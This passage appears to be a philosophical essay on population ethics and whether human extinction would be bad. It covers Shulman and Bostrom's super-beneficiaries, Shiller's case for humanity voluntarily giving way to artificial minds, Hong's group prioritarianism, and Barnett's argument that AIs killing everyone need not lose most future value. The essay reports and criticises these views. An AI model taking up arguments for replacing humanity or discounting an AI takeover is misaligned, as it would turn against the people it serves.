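3. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

If we start with the very happy population in condition 3 and apply condition 2 repeatedly, each step lowers welfare slightly and increases the number of people. Eventually we reach an enormous population with lives barely worth living, which is at least as good as the original. If everyone in it then becomes very slightly happier, though still barely above zero, that is an improvement by condition 1. The enormous population is then better than the very happy one, which contradicts condition 3.

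The total view gives up condition 3, and the average view gives up condition 2. A critical-level view also gives up condition 2, because no increase in numbers can make up for a drop from just above the critical level to just below it. Arrhenius's later theorems use weaker conditions that are even harder to reject. Philosophers can still question background assumptions, such as that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. But since each of these views gives up a condition, a critic can't dismiss the total view, or a wish for a very large future based on it, just because it has one unwelcome result.

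### Better or worse for whom?

Perhaps we shouldn't add up lives at all. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, suggests that people who recoil from extinction are often imagining the painful deaths that would lead up to it. If everybody freely chose to have no children and was content with the choice, extinction wouldn't be worse for anyone. On this kind of view, we also can't say whether A is better than C, because nobody exists in both futures and those who would live in one lose nothing if we choose the other.

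The view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone runs into trouble when our choices affect who is born. In one case from Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked, so his laziness was worse for them. In a second case, a whole country adopts a cheap but dangerous energy policy. Over two centuries the policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so the people killed by the leak would never have been born under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the dangerous policy was not worse for any of them. This is the non-identity problem. In the *Transcript of a talk on the non-identity problem by Derek Parfit*, Parfit says that such a policy clearly could make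 things go worse. His No-Difference View is that the deaths are just as bad in the second case as in the first.

McMahan has tried to connect our reasons for creating people to what is good for them. According to Da Silva, he holds that a person can benefit from coming into existence even though she would not have been worse off otherwise. On this account, we have a reason to create a happier person rather than a less happy one. McMahan thinks this suggests that we also have a reason to create the happier person rather than nobody. If he is right, extinction is a loss even though it is not a loss for anyone.

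Many people want to stop short of that. They think it is bad to create a miserable person but not good, in itself, to create a happy one. This is the procreation asymmetry, and it seems to recommend extinction, since any long future will contain some miserable people and the happiness of the rest would count for nothing. Mogensen argues that it does no such thing. He adapts an example along these lines:

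| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new people | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Two mildly good lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life and one good life | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The third outcome is better than the second, because the same people exist and Cal gains more than Ben loses. According to the asymmetry, the first outcome is not better than the second, since Ben and Cal both have lives worth living in the second. The first can't be better than the third either, because it would then also be better than the second. So adding a bad life and a good life together need not make things worse. The philosopher John Broome calls the neutrality of happy lives "greedy", because adding happy lives can cancel out something bad.

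This greed also works in the other direction. Suppose that Ann's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Ben comes into existence at 1. That looks like a gain plus something neutral, but the asymmetry implies that it isn't an improvement. It would be better still if both of them were at 5, and the asymmetry implies that even this is no better than Ann living alone at 5. Mogensen points out that this is a problem for Frick, who hoped to say that humanity's final value makes its survival good even if happy lives are neutral. The neutral lives could cancel out that value as well. The asymmetry may give us no reason to want either humanity's extinction or its survival.

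### Three positions on extinction

Torres sorts views about extinction by whether the objection is to the process of dying out or to the state of the world afterwards. On an *equivalence* view, extinction is bad only to the extent that dying out involves suffering or cuts lives short. On a *further-loss* view, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. On a *pro-extinctionist* view, the world would be better without humanity, though most people who hold this view condemn killing anyone to bring that about. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and thinks a violent end would be horrific enough to justify great efforts to prevent it.

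To see where each theory belongs, suppose that people die out painlessly and by choice, and that A or C would otherwise have followed:

| Theory | If A would have followed | If C would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Further loss of 800 billion | Further loss of 10,000 billion |
| Average view | Depends on how good other lives were | Depends on how good other lives were |
| Critical level of 20 | Further loss of 600 billion | Extinction is better |
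| Narrow person-affecting view | No further loss | No further loss |
| Procreation asymmetry | Neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse |

Most of these theories don't always support the same position. Even the total view would become pro-extinctionist if we expected future lives to be bad on balance. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who expected them to be good, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable.

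Da Silva argues that extinction could be the better outcome if the people who caused it gained enough from doing so. On the total view, eight billion people would each have to gain 100 to make up for losing A, which is more than the value of a whole life in A, and 1,250 to make up for losing C. So his point is correct but has little bearing on any choice we are likely to face. It matters more on the average view. Suppose, setting earlier lives aside again, that the present generation could raise its welfare to 90 by using up everything that later people would need. Adding the people in A would then lower the average.

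People who hold an equivalence view are the least troubled by peaceful replacement. If humans willingly died out and left the Earth to intelligent machines, Torres would see nothing bad in the human extinction, but would also have no reason to welcome it for the sake of the machines' future happiness. On the total view, the value of the replacement would depend on how many machines there would be and how well they would live.

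### Arguments for an empty world

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues that it would be better if there were no more conscious life. His argument depends on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure, which he thinks also explains the asymmetry about having children. He holds that when someone exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. When they never exist, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure isn't bad because nobody misses it. On this view, existing has disadvantages compared with never existing, and no advantages. Since every life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, for aliens and happy machines as much as for us.

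Mogensen replies with another example, which compares two lives that each have two stages. The first life has a mild pleasure of 1 at each stage and no pain. Benatar says that we should be indifferent between a painless life and never existing. The second life has great happiness of 5 in the first stage and slight pain of −1 in the second. Benatar claims that this life is worse than never existing. But it seems better for the person than the first life, and if it is, it can't be worse than never existing. Benatar could deny that the second life is better, but he would then have to say that great happiness is never worth a slight pain, such as a blister from a wonderful week in the mountains.

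In December 2025 Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Mogensen for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours about arguments that seem to favour extinction. Mogensen thinks extinction would still be very bad, but that these arguments should make us somewhat less sure of that. Qureshi and Wiblin divide them into arguments about how humans treat animals and arguments that give suffering more weight than happiness.

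Humans take over the habitats of wild animals and so prevent many of them from existing. Whether this is a loss depends partly on whether those animals' lives would be worth living, which experts disagree about. If their lives would be barely worth living, we may face a choice between a smaller number of rich human lives and a vast number of slightly good animal lives. A person who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion might have to prefer the animals, while someone who rejects it can consistently prefer the humans.

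Farmed animals raise the opposite worry, that humans create too many lives that are not worth living. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that people may turn against this in future, as they turned against slavery. He also finds a hidden assumption in the case for extinction, that enough bad lives can outweigh any good ones. People who reject the Repugnant Conclusion have reason to doubt this. They think that some number of wonderful lives is better than any number of lives barely worth living. If they also think that enough lives barely worth living could make up for any number of lives barely *not* worth living, then, given some more technical assumptions, the wonderful lives could also make up for any number of those bad lives.

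This argument would justify very little if farmed animals are in constant agony. Mogensen cites a study that concludes American broiler chickens have lives worth living, and another author who calls them the most wretched of all farm animals. Their lives are "barely" not worth living only if a fairly hopeful view of their condition is correct. He advises us to be suspicious of the argument because it is so convenient.

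Negative utilitarians think we should aim only to minimise suffering, and a world with no sentient beings would have none. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected that they would have to approve of painlessly killing everyone. As Mogensen notes, they would favour the end of *all* sentient life, so they needn't favour human extinction if animals would go on suffering without us. 80,000 Hours adds that many negative utilitarians care less about causing extinction than about preventing futures in which someone deliberately creates suffering on a vast scale.

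A more moderate view allows happiness to outweigh most suffering, but not the very worst. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a splendid city depends on the misery of one child, and a few citizens leave because they can't accept this. Mogensen offers an argument that supports them. Suppose that enough slightly bad lives could outweigh any number of wonderful ones, and that some number of lives spent in torture is worse than any number of slightly bad lives, such as lives containing nothing but an occasional irritating buzz. It follows that this number of tortured lives outweighs any number of wonderful lives. If we expect that much torture in the future, we seem to have a reason to prefer that there be no future.

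One response is that enough irritating buzzes would be worse than torture. Another is that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them, which would also answer the argument about farmed animals, at least if their lives are only slightly bad. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen also suggests accepting the conclusion but supposing that the only suffering that can't be compensated for is more extreme than anyone will ever experience. That is easier to believe about humans than about everything that might come after us, since, as he points out, artificial minds could have a much greater capacity than ours for both happiness and misery.

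## Whether humanity should give way to beings with better lives

Artificial minds with a great capacity for happiness could be a problem for humanity even if they never suffered. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a creature of this kind, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains far more from anything we give up than we lose. If it would enjoy my dinner a thousand times as much as I would, total happiness would rise if it ate my dinner, and might rise further if it ate me. Utilitarians seem to have to approve, even if we all end up in what Nozick called "the monster's maw".

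Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers may one day build utility monsters, which have so far been imaginary. They find the word "monster" insulting to beings that might be pleasant, so they use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They distinguish this from the more disputed idea of a super-patient, whose interests count for more than ours because it has a higher moral status. Even if a super-beneficiary's interests count only as much as ours, it has a strong claim to resources, such as a power station, that could benefit it more than us.

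### How to get more good out of less

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, and several of them require nothing very exotic. Software can be copied quickly, so a few digital minds could become billions within a human lifetime. They would also need little energy. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Fast hardware might let a mind live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

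Other ways to give designed beings better lives depend on what makes a life go well. If it is pleasure, designers could leave out the boredom that dulls our enjoyments. They could also avoid making pains stronger than pleasures. Evolution may have made ours that way because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. If a life goes well when you get what you want, a designer could build a mind that wants only that there be at least fourteen stars. It would have what it wanted for billions of years, though few people would envy it. Some philosophers don't count such odd desires, but a designer could meet their standard with minds that wanted friendship and knowledge and had plenty of both in a virtual world.

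The welfare that a given amount of resources can produce also depends on the size of the minds using them. If welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, a vast number of tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and if it rises faster, a few giant minds would, so human-sized minds would be best only by coincidence.

Since the list covers so many theories of welfare, at least one item on it will probably work if digital minds can be sentient at all. But *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* fairly objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't distinguish between one being who outweighs us and many beings who do so collectively. A billion digital minds with lives like ours could outweigh me only if we add up their claims. Someone who thinks that morality compares individuals' claims one at a time could say that none of them has a stronger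 claim than I do. She could not say this about a single being who stood to lose a thousand times as much as I do.

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews three books that argue for giving animals and artificial beings more consideration. According to the review, the books' arguments come close to supporting a radical demotion of humanity, but their authors all stop short of endorsing it, perhaps without good reason. Derek Shiller does endorse such a demotion.

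### Shiller's case for stepping aside

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we choose, so that they could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy the beauty of a theorem. It also assumes that we could fairly easily build them without our faults. Evolution equipped us to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have, and treat one another cruelly.

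He then defends what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. It says that if a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even when this changes who will exist. The argument goes like this:

1. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans while using fewer resources.
2. Resources are finite, so whatever supports humans can't support artificial beings.
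3. Switching to artificial beings would therefore make later generations much better off, for a fairly small sacrifice on our part.
4. So, once we can make such beings, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller rules out forcing this replacement on living people, and he doesn't ask anyone to die early. Humanity could disappear in a single change of generations or shrink gradually over several, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company. People who wanted natural children might still have a right to them. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do", but not that carrying on would be wrong. In a footnote, he goes further and says it is about as plausible that artificial beings should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

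Shiller's argument depends mainly on the Future Beneficence Principle. He supports it by comparison with a principle that few people would give up, that we should not improve our own lives by doing far greater harm to future generations. It is hard to accept this duty not to harm while denying any duty to benefit, because a policy that changes who will exist makes no particular future person worse off, as Parfit's non-identity problem shows. To condemn such a policy, we have to say that we should choose a future with better-off people over one with worse-off people, which also gives us a reason to choose the better-off artificial beings. Shiller adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the far future, so we could hardly adopt any if good effects didn't count as well.

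This is a strong argument, and it doesn't need the total view. A person can deny that we have any reason to create happy beings and still agree that, if we are going to create somebody, we should create whoever will have the better life. Shiller compares his principle with Savulescu's, which says that parents should choose the child who can expect the best life. However, Savulescu's principle covers only the parents' own possible children. Few people think that a couple should use a stranger's embryo because the resulting child would be slightly happier. Shiller replies, in effect, that where a child comes from is morally irrelevant, but many parents would disagree, and not necessarily because they are confused.

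Shiller also considers the objection that imperfection makes our lives better, because getting everything we want without effort brings little satisfaction. He answers that designers could give artificial beings limitations too. He adds that humans would be remarkably lucky to have exactly the right amount of misery already, and that nobody teaches their children to waste money so that they will enjoy solvency more. To the objection that we could improve humans instead, he replies that this would probably be harder than creating new beings, because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space.

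Readers who reject the conclusion can deny that we could make artificial minds, that we could know we had made them, or that we owe much to future generations. They can also point to something in us that a replacement would lack, though Shiller thinks that choosing naturalness would be ad hoc. Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things gives them a better argument, but it protects humanity only from slightly better replacements, and Shiller is writing about much better ones.

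Shiller opens with a charge of egoism, saying that "there is something selfish" about the fear that cleverer machines will end our species. At the end he makes a separate charge of speciesism, comparing attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. A woman who fears that a machine will kill her is thinking of herself, but she is entitled to, and the limits Shiller himself sets rule out killing her. If she is only sad that humanity will fade away centuries after her death, the charge she has to answer is speciesism.

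### Replacing people one at a time

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) wants to give people who care only about welfare a reason to keep humanity. He first shows why this is difficult. Suppose the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times that human's welfare. Under a principle Hong calls Beneficent Replacement, exchanging any happy human for ten such beings makes the world better. If this principle is true and a world of 100 humans is replaced one human at a time, the final world, which contains no humans, is better than all the earlier ones.

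Every exchange is an improvement according to most theories. If each human has a welfare of 1, the first exchange raises the total from 100 to 1,099 and the average from 1 to about 10. Prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of everyone's welfare. Each exchange then subtracts 1 and adds 100, because the ten newcomers count for 10 each. Even someone who ignored all welfare above the human maximum would prefer ten beings at the maximum to one. On a critical-level view, an exchange would be worse only if the critical level were above the welfare of the super-beneficiaries, and in that case an empty world would be better than either population.

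Someone with a strict person-affecting view can say that no exchange is an improvement, because nobody is better off for it. But they can't say that the worlds before and after the exchange are equally good. If the two were equally good, and one of the newcomers, whom Hong calls Super Siri, then became even happier, the resulting world would be better than the one just after the exchange. It would therefore also be better than the one before the exchange, although it would be better for nobody who lived there. To avoid this contradiction, they have to say that we can't rank the worlds. This blocks the argument for replacing humans without giving us a reason to keep them.

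### Fairness between groups

Hong himself proposes being prioritarian about groups. He begins with cases in which group membership seems to matter. In one, two people are equally well off and equally qualified for a job, but one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Many people think hiring that person would do more good. In another, a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of welfare each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 humans 1 unit each and leave no polar bears. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would save the bears. Hong thinks we can explain such judgments by fairness to groups, without valuing anything except welfare.

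If *H* is the total welfare of humans and *S* the total welfare of super-beneficiaries, the value of the world is

*g*(*H*) + *g*(*S*)

where *g* is a concave function, meaning that it rises less and less steeply. Each extra unit of welfare in a group then adds less value than the one before.

To see how this blocks Beneficent Replacement, let *g* be the square root and start with resources for 10,000 humans. The early exchanges are still great improvements. But when only ten humans remain, the super-beneficiaries as a group are already so well off that adding more of them is worth less than keeping the humans. The world scores about 3,163.9 with ten humans left and 3,162.3 with none, so the best world has some humans in it.

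Ten out of 10,000 is 0.1%, which matches Hong's figure for humans' share when super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans. If they were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get 0.01%. Hong also reports that the natural logarithm, which is more concave than the square root, would divide resources about equally, but the split is exactly equal whatever the difference in efficiency.

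A general formula shows how much depends on this choice. (The derivation is this author's own calculation, not Hong's.) Let humans receive a share *x* of all resources, let super-beneficiaries be *k* times as efficient, and let *g* raise welfare to a power *p* between 0 and 1. The value of the world is proportional to

*x*ᵖ + *k*ᵖ(1 − *x*)ᵖ

At the best split, a tiny transfer gains as much for one group as it loses for the other:

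*p x*ᵖ⁻¹ = *p k*ᵖ(1 − *x*)ᵖ⁻¹

Solving this for *x* gives

*x* = 1 / (1 + *k*ᵃ), where *a* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

For the square root, *p* is ½ and *a* is 1, so *x* is 1/1,001. As *p* approaches zero, *x* approaches one half, the same as for the logarithm. The formula also works for the still more concave function −1/*W*, with *p* set at −1. The following shares are for super-beneficiaries 1,000 times as efficient as humans:

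| Value of a group with total welfare *W* | Best share for humans |
|---|---|
| *W* to the power ¾ | One billionth |
| Square root of *W* | 0.1% |
| *W* to the power ¼ | 9% |
| Logarithm of *W* | 50% |
| −1/*W* | 97% |

Fairness between groups could therefore leave humanity with almost nothing or almost everything. Hong presents his theory as a family of views and doesn't claim to know which function is right. The square root also gives humanity rather little protection, since wiping out the last humans lowers the value of the world by about 0.05%, and the super-beneficiaries could make up for this by becoming 0.1% more efficient.

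### Testing the theory

The results also depend on what counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like the total view. Either way, it implies that the super-beneficiaries should replace us. But if 200 human nations each counted as a group and the super-beneficiaries counted as one, humans would get about 17% of resources with the square root and 99.5% with the logarithm. The super-beneficiaries would presumably then divide into nations too, to increase their share.

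Hong wants to exclude arbitrary groups, such as people whose surnames begin with K. He suggests that a relevant difference usually helps explain large gaps in welfare, as the difference between humans and super-beneficiaries does. He admits that this isn't a full theory, and says we can't decide which groups are relevant without consulting our judgments about how to divide resources between them. That may be a reasonable way to build a theory, but a person who doubts that humans should keep a share will also doubt that they are a relevant group, so she is unlikely to be persuaded.

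Hong worries most about a case he calls Neglect the Masses. It involves a handful of extremely well-off royals, the Few, and an enormous population with lives barely worth living, the Masses. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or add one royal with a merely okay life. If *g* is concave enough and the Masses are numerous enough, the theory implies that we should add the royal.

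Neither the square root nor the logarithm is concave enough for this. Suppose there are ten royals with welfare 100 each, a new royal would have welfare 10, and the Masses are a million people with welfare 0.1 each. Doubling the Masses' welfare adds 131 to the value of the world with the square root and 0.69 with the logarithm, while adding the royal adds only 0.16 and 0.01, respectively. With −1/*W*, adding the royal increases value more. So the objection counts mainly against functions like the one that gave humans 97%. But the logarithm still treats equal percentage gains as equally good, which has the uncomfortable result that the new royal's 10 units are worth as much as 1,000 units spread among the Masses.

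One of Hong's replies is to measure a group's welfare differently, giving more weight to the average as the group grows. The other is to accept the result. He points out that we are the Few compared with insects and the Masses compared with super-beneficiaries. A theory that always favoured the Masses might give everything to the insects, and one that always favoured the Few might give everything to the super-beneficiaries. He is content with a theory in between, and says that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival". This is candid, but it means he chose the theory partly because it saves us. A super-beneficiary could fairly ask whether we would have accepted it if we had been the efficient ones, and people who would sacrifice the mall for the polar bears can say yes.

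Without a further principle, the theory seems to imply that oppression can improve the world. Suppose a single group has a total welfare of 1,000, and a government oppresses its bald members just enough to turn them into a separate group. If a group's value is the square root of its total welfare, one group at 1,000 is worth about 32, but two groups at about 500 each are worth about 45 together. Hong avoids this result with the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, under which we can't compare populations that contain different groups. He admits that the oppression therefore doesn't make the world worse either.

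This principle threatens Hong's conclusion, since a world of super-beneficiaries and a world of humans contain different groups. He answers that humanity already exists. Humans could share the world with super-beneficiaries, or die out and leave it to them. Both futures contain the same two groups at some time, so we can compare them, and replacement is worse. But a future in which nobody ever creates super-beneficiaries contains only one group, so the theory doesn't let us compare it with replacement. If super-beneficiaries were certain to replace us, we would have to choose between these last two futures, and the theory wouldn't help us choose.

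The theory has two further gaps. If humanity's past is enough to make it a group in the later world, past human welfare should presumably count towards *H*, and Hong does count the past when he discusses reparations. With the square root and the same efficiency, humans should then get a share only if their past welfare is less than a thousandth of what they could gain from all remaining resources. That is likely if they can use other galaxies, but not if they have one planet and a few thousand years. The second gap concerns new kinds of mind. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If a new kind arrived just as humans died out, that future would contain a group that the shared future lacked, and the theory would no longer imply that it was worse.

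### What living people can refuse

Even if a world of successors would be better, it might still be wrong to bring it about. Many people think that it is generous, but not a duty, to give your possessions to a stranger who would benefit more from them, and that it is wrong to give away other people's. On such views, humans could keep what they own even if a machine would benefit far more from it.

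Shiller respects this by ruling out force, but complete replacement would then need almost everybody's agreement. If nine people in ten chose to have no children, the descendants of the remaining tenth could still repopulate the Earth. People could also be pressured into having no children without any violence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that competition from cheap digital workers might push wages below what humans need to live on. A basic income might not help if digital minds had an equal right to it. If eight million of them doubled in number every month, after twenty months each recipient's share would be about a thousandth of what it had been. People who have no children because they can't afford to feed them haven't consented to being replaced. Voluntary replacement would therefore require secure incomes for humans, and probably limits on copying digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom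 think such limits could be fair, since we would surely restrict human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

People now alive may also object to creating super-beneficiaries at all. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that we might owe such beings our resources once they existed, and that this is a reason not to create them. We accept similar reasoning elsewhere, though it may look like a trick for avoiding an obligation. A couple may decide against a fourth child for the sake of the three they have, even though they would have to feed a fourth if they had one. However, the argument mainly protects people who already exist. It applies much less to people born centuries from now, since creating super-beneficiaries would change which people were born.

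Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, examines a similar duty to replace ourselves, but with genetically enhanced descendants instead of machines. He formulates a principle that we must use enhancement to create posthumans with substantially more valuable lives, and accepts that impartial beneficence could then make our extinction a duty. He rejects the principle for three reasons. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably have to live side by side, perhaps in conflict. The generations in between would bear large burdens for a benefit that might never arrive, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway. And we don't know what posthumans would value, so we could no more plan a good life for them than a chimpanzee could for a human.

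A utilitarian could reply that a long and happy enough future would outweigh the losses. Shiller can't rely on this reply, since his principle applies only when our own losses are comparatively small. Rueda's doubt about values is a weaker objection to machines if, as Shiller assumes, we can choose what they are like. But we could still choose badly. For example, a designer might make a trillion minds that cared only about the number of stars and believe that he had created paradise. Rueda also suggests that posthumans might become dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek extinction in favour of something better. By Shiller's principle, his artificial beings should also give way whenever a better model became available.

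### Barnett's challenge to the case for delay

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, often want to slow down AI development. They usually argue that extinction would destroy nearly all the value the future could hold, so even a small reduction in the risk matters more than getting the benefits of AI sooner. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued that this case rests on an unstated preference for the human species. An asteroid that killed everybody would end civilisation, but AIs that killed everybody might build a civilisation of their own and fill it with good lives. Most of the future's value would then be lost only if AI lives were worth much less than ours, and Barnett thinks that people who favour delay rarely give evidence that they would be.

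AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that many people at AI companies lean towards utilitarianism and might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Both worries could be justified, since the people who build AI are mostly not the people who want to delay it.

Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for those alive at the time, but he thinks delaying advanced AI would be bad for them too, because it might cure the diseases of old age. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause. If AI would have saved them all, the pause would lead to far more deaths among people alive today than it could be expected to prevent. On these figures, a pause is worthwhile for them only if each year of it reduces the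 risk by more than 0.83 percentage points. One critic replied that he expected a larger reduction. It is also optimistic to assume that AI would save everyone who would die during the pause. If it would save only a quarter of them, a reduction of about 0.2 points a year would be enough.

Other replies concerned the value of an AI civilisation. One critic said that Barnett was making a strong claim by treating it as comparable to ours, and couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesist. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could be much better than ours or much worse, and that we have little evidence either way. Another critic said that we share genes and culture with the next generation, so it will care about much of what we care about, whereas AIs probably won't. Barnett replied that AIs will learn from human data, and that every human generation dies and leaves the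 world to others anyway. The critic added that we have inherited obligations to later generations and have no right to trade away their influence.

Barnett is right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour humans. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the AIs would feel nothing and a 1% chance that they would have 1,000 times our welfare. Their expected welfare is ten times ours. Even so, someone with no preference for humans could want to wait until we know more. If AI lives can be that good, we could still create them after a delay, whereas nobody could undo a takeover by AIs that turned out to feel nothing. She would have to believe that we are likely to learn something useful in the meantime, and that we would act on it.

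Barnett describes two futures to show that most people don't care very much about the species. In one, everybody now alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everybody gets two hellish years and a painful death, and new biological humans take over. He expects most people to choose the utopia, and they surely would. But they would be choosing a much better life for themselves and everyone they know, so their choice would show only that they don't value the species above everything else. To find out whether they value it at all, we should give the living the same hundred good years in both futures and change only who comes after them.

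## Whether others in the universe would do as well

In the first of Barnett's two futures, aliens settle the Earth after the last human has died. If aliens like these would come anyway, human extinction would be a much smaller loss to the universe than if nobody ever came. People who think human extinction would be a disaster for the whole universe usually assume that nobody would come. Their critics find this conceited, because it makes the value of everything depend on one species.

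### Importance without vanity

The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), argues that humanity may be immensely important, but that we don't yet know. He distinguishes a thing's value from its significance. A toothache is just as bad in a large universe as in a small one, so its value doesn't depend on its surroundings. A thing's significance is how much attention it deserves, which depends on what else of value is in view. Someone who has just witnessed a terrible accident should not be worrying about a stain on his suit, though the stain is just as bad as it was. A thing has *cosmic* significance if it still deserves attention when we take everything into account.

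Kahane argues that if there is no life elsewhere, humans and the Earth's other sentient animals may be the only things in the universe that matter at all. Space is nearly all empty, and it doesn't matter in itself if a lifeless planet explodes. People who feel insignificant when they look at the night sky are imagining themselves lost in a crowd that may not exist. A person in agony among thousands of others is easy to overlook, but if only one person is suffering, it makes no difference whether she cries out in a closet or a vast empty hall. To give humans a special place among sentient animals, Kahane also has to assume that our intelligence brings a higher kind of value, or at least much more of it, which most people accept. If there are many other civilisations, our significance is greatly diluted.

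A belief in humanity's importance is therefore partly a belief about biology and astronomy. It may be false, but a person can hold it without vanity. Williams would say the belief makes no sense, because the universe has no point of view. Kahane answers that Williams confuses where value comes from with how widely we look for it. Even if all value comes from human attitudes, we can still ask how our affairs compare with everything else that deserves our concern, wherever it is.

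Kahane admits that *wanting* to be the most important thing in the universe is somewhat megalomaniac. But if we are the most important thing, we can't take any credit for it. Being better than cosmic dust is not very impressive, and in a universe with no other minds, even a snail's faint awareness would be precious. Nobody else would be there to admire us. We also wouldn't be important as individuals, since each of us is one of billions. Someone who believed this would have more reason to feel burdened than flattered.

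Kahane also thinks that being alone would make us more valuable, just as an antique statue is worth more if it is the only one of its kind. This is plausible for statues, and perhaps for a civilisation's art, but a child's pain would be no worse if there were no other children.

His notion of significance is also a poor guide to how much would be lost if we went extinct, because that depends on whether anyone would take our place. Suppose there are a million happy civilisations in galaxies too distant for any of them ever to reach ours. We would be about a millionth as significant as if we were alone, but our extinction would still leave our galaxy empty, and just as many good lives would be lost.

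### What a replacement would save

In 2022 Maxwell Tabarrok argued that discovering intelligent aliens nearby should radically change how people think about human extinction. He was writing for longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, and in particular for those who also care about animals and aliens. Suppose a telescope detected city lights on a planet orbiting the nearest star. Two rare civilisations would be very unlikely to be neighbours, so there would probably be billions more in the galaxy. If we died out, some of them would settle the planets we would have settled, so if we survived and settled those planets, we would mostly be keeping others out. Even microbes on a nearby planet would be some evidence that civilisations are common, because they would suggest that life begins easily. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Tabarrok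 as calling the rate at which valuable life arises "an essential but unknown parameter" for longtermists.

His argument fits into a short formula. Let *V* be the value of the future that humanity would have if it survived. Let *q* be the chance that others would use the same resources if we didn't, and let *r* be the value of their future relative to ours, so that *r* = 1 means that they would do equally well. If we die out, the expected value of what replaces us is *qrV*, so

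loss = *V* − *qrV* = *V*(1 − *qr*)

| Chance of replacement (*q*) | Relative value (*r*) | Loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | *V* |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6*V* |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01*V* |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.25*V* |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.08*V* |

If beings who would do 80% as well as us had an even chance of replacing us, our extinction would still lose more than half the expected value of our future. In the fourth row, the others would create more misery than happiness, so our extinction would be worse than if it left the universe empty. In the last row, they would do so much better than us that our survival would be a small loss, at least if we ignore what it means to the people now alive.

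The third row uses figures that the philosopher William MacAskill suggested in 2023 as a reasonable view. He gave a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve if *Homo sapiens* died out, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the star systems we would have settled. If the two events are independent, the chance that neither happens is only 1%. But they probably aren't, since both are more likely if intelligence evolves easily. If either both happened or neither did, *q* would be 0.9 and the loss would be 0.1*V*, ten times as large.

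Tabarrok concludes that replacement would overturn Parfit's judgment about nuclear war. If aliens will fill the universe anyway, the first 99% of deaths matter much more than the last 1%. This doesn't follow unless replacement is almost perfect. Suppose humanity's future would contain ten thousand trillion good lives. A loss of 0.01*V* is then a hundred trillion lives, while the smaller war kills about 7.9 billion people. For the smaller war to do more harm than the extra step to extinction, *qr* would have to be within about a millionth of 1. (This assumes the total view. On a person-affecting view, Parfit's judgment was already wrong without any aliens.)

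The argument works better as advice about priorities. If nobody would replace us, a project that reduces the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 0.01*V*, and so is one that would make our future 1% better if we survive, as we probably will. With *q* at 0.99 and *r* at 1, the first project is worth only 0.0001*V*, while the second is still worth about 0.01*V*. *Longtermist implications* therefore suggests that, if others would use most of the resources about as well as we would, longtermists should worry less about nuclear war and engineered pandemics and more about whether any civilisation we send into space will be good.

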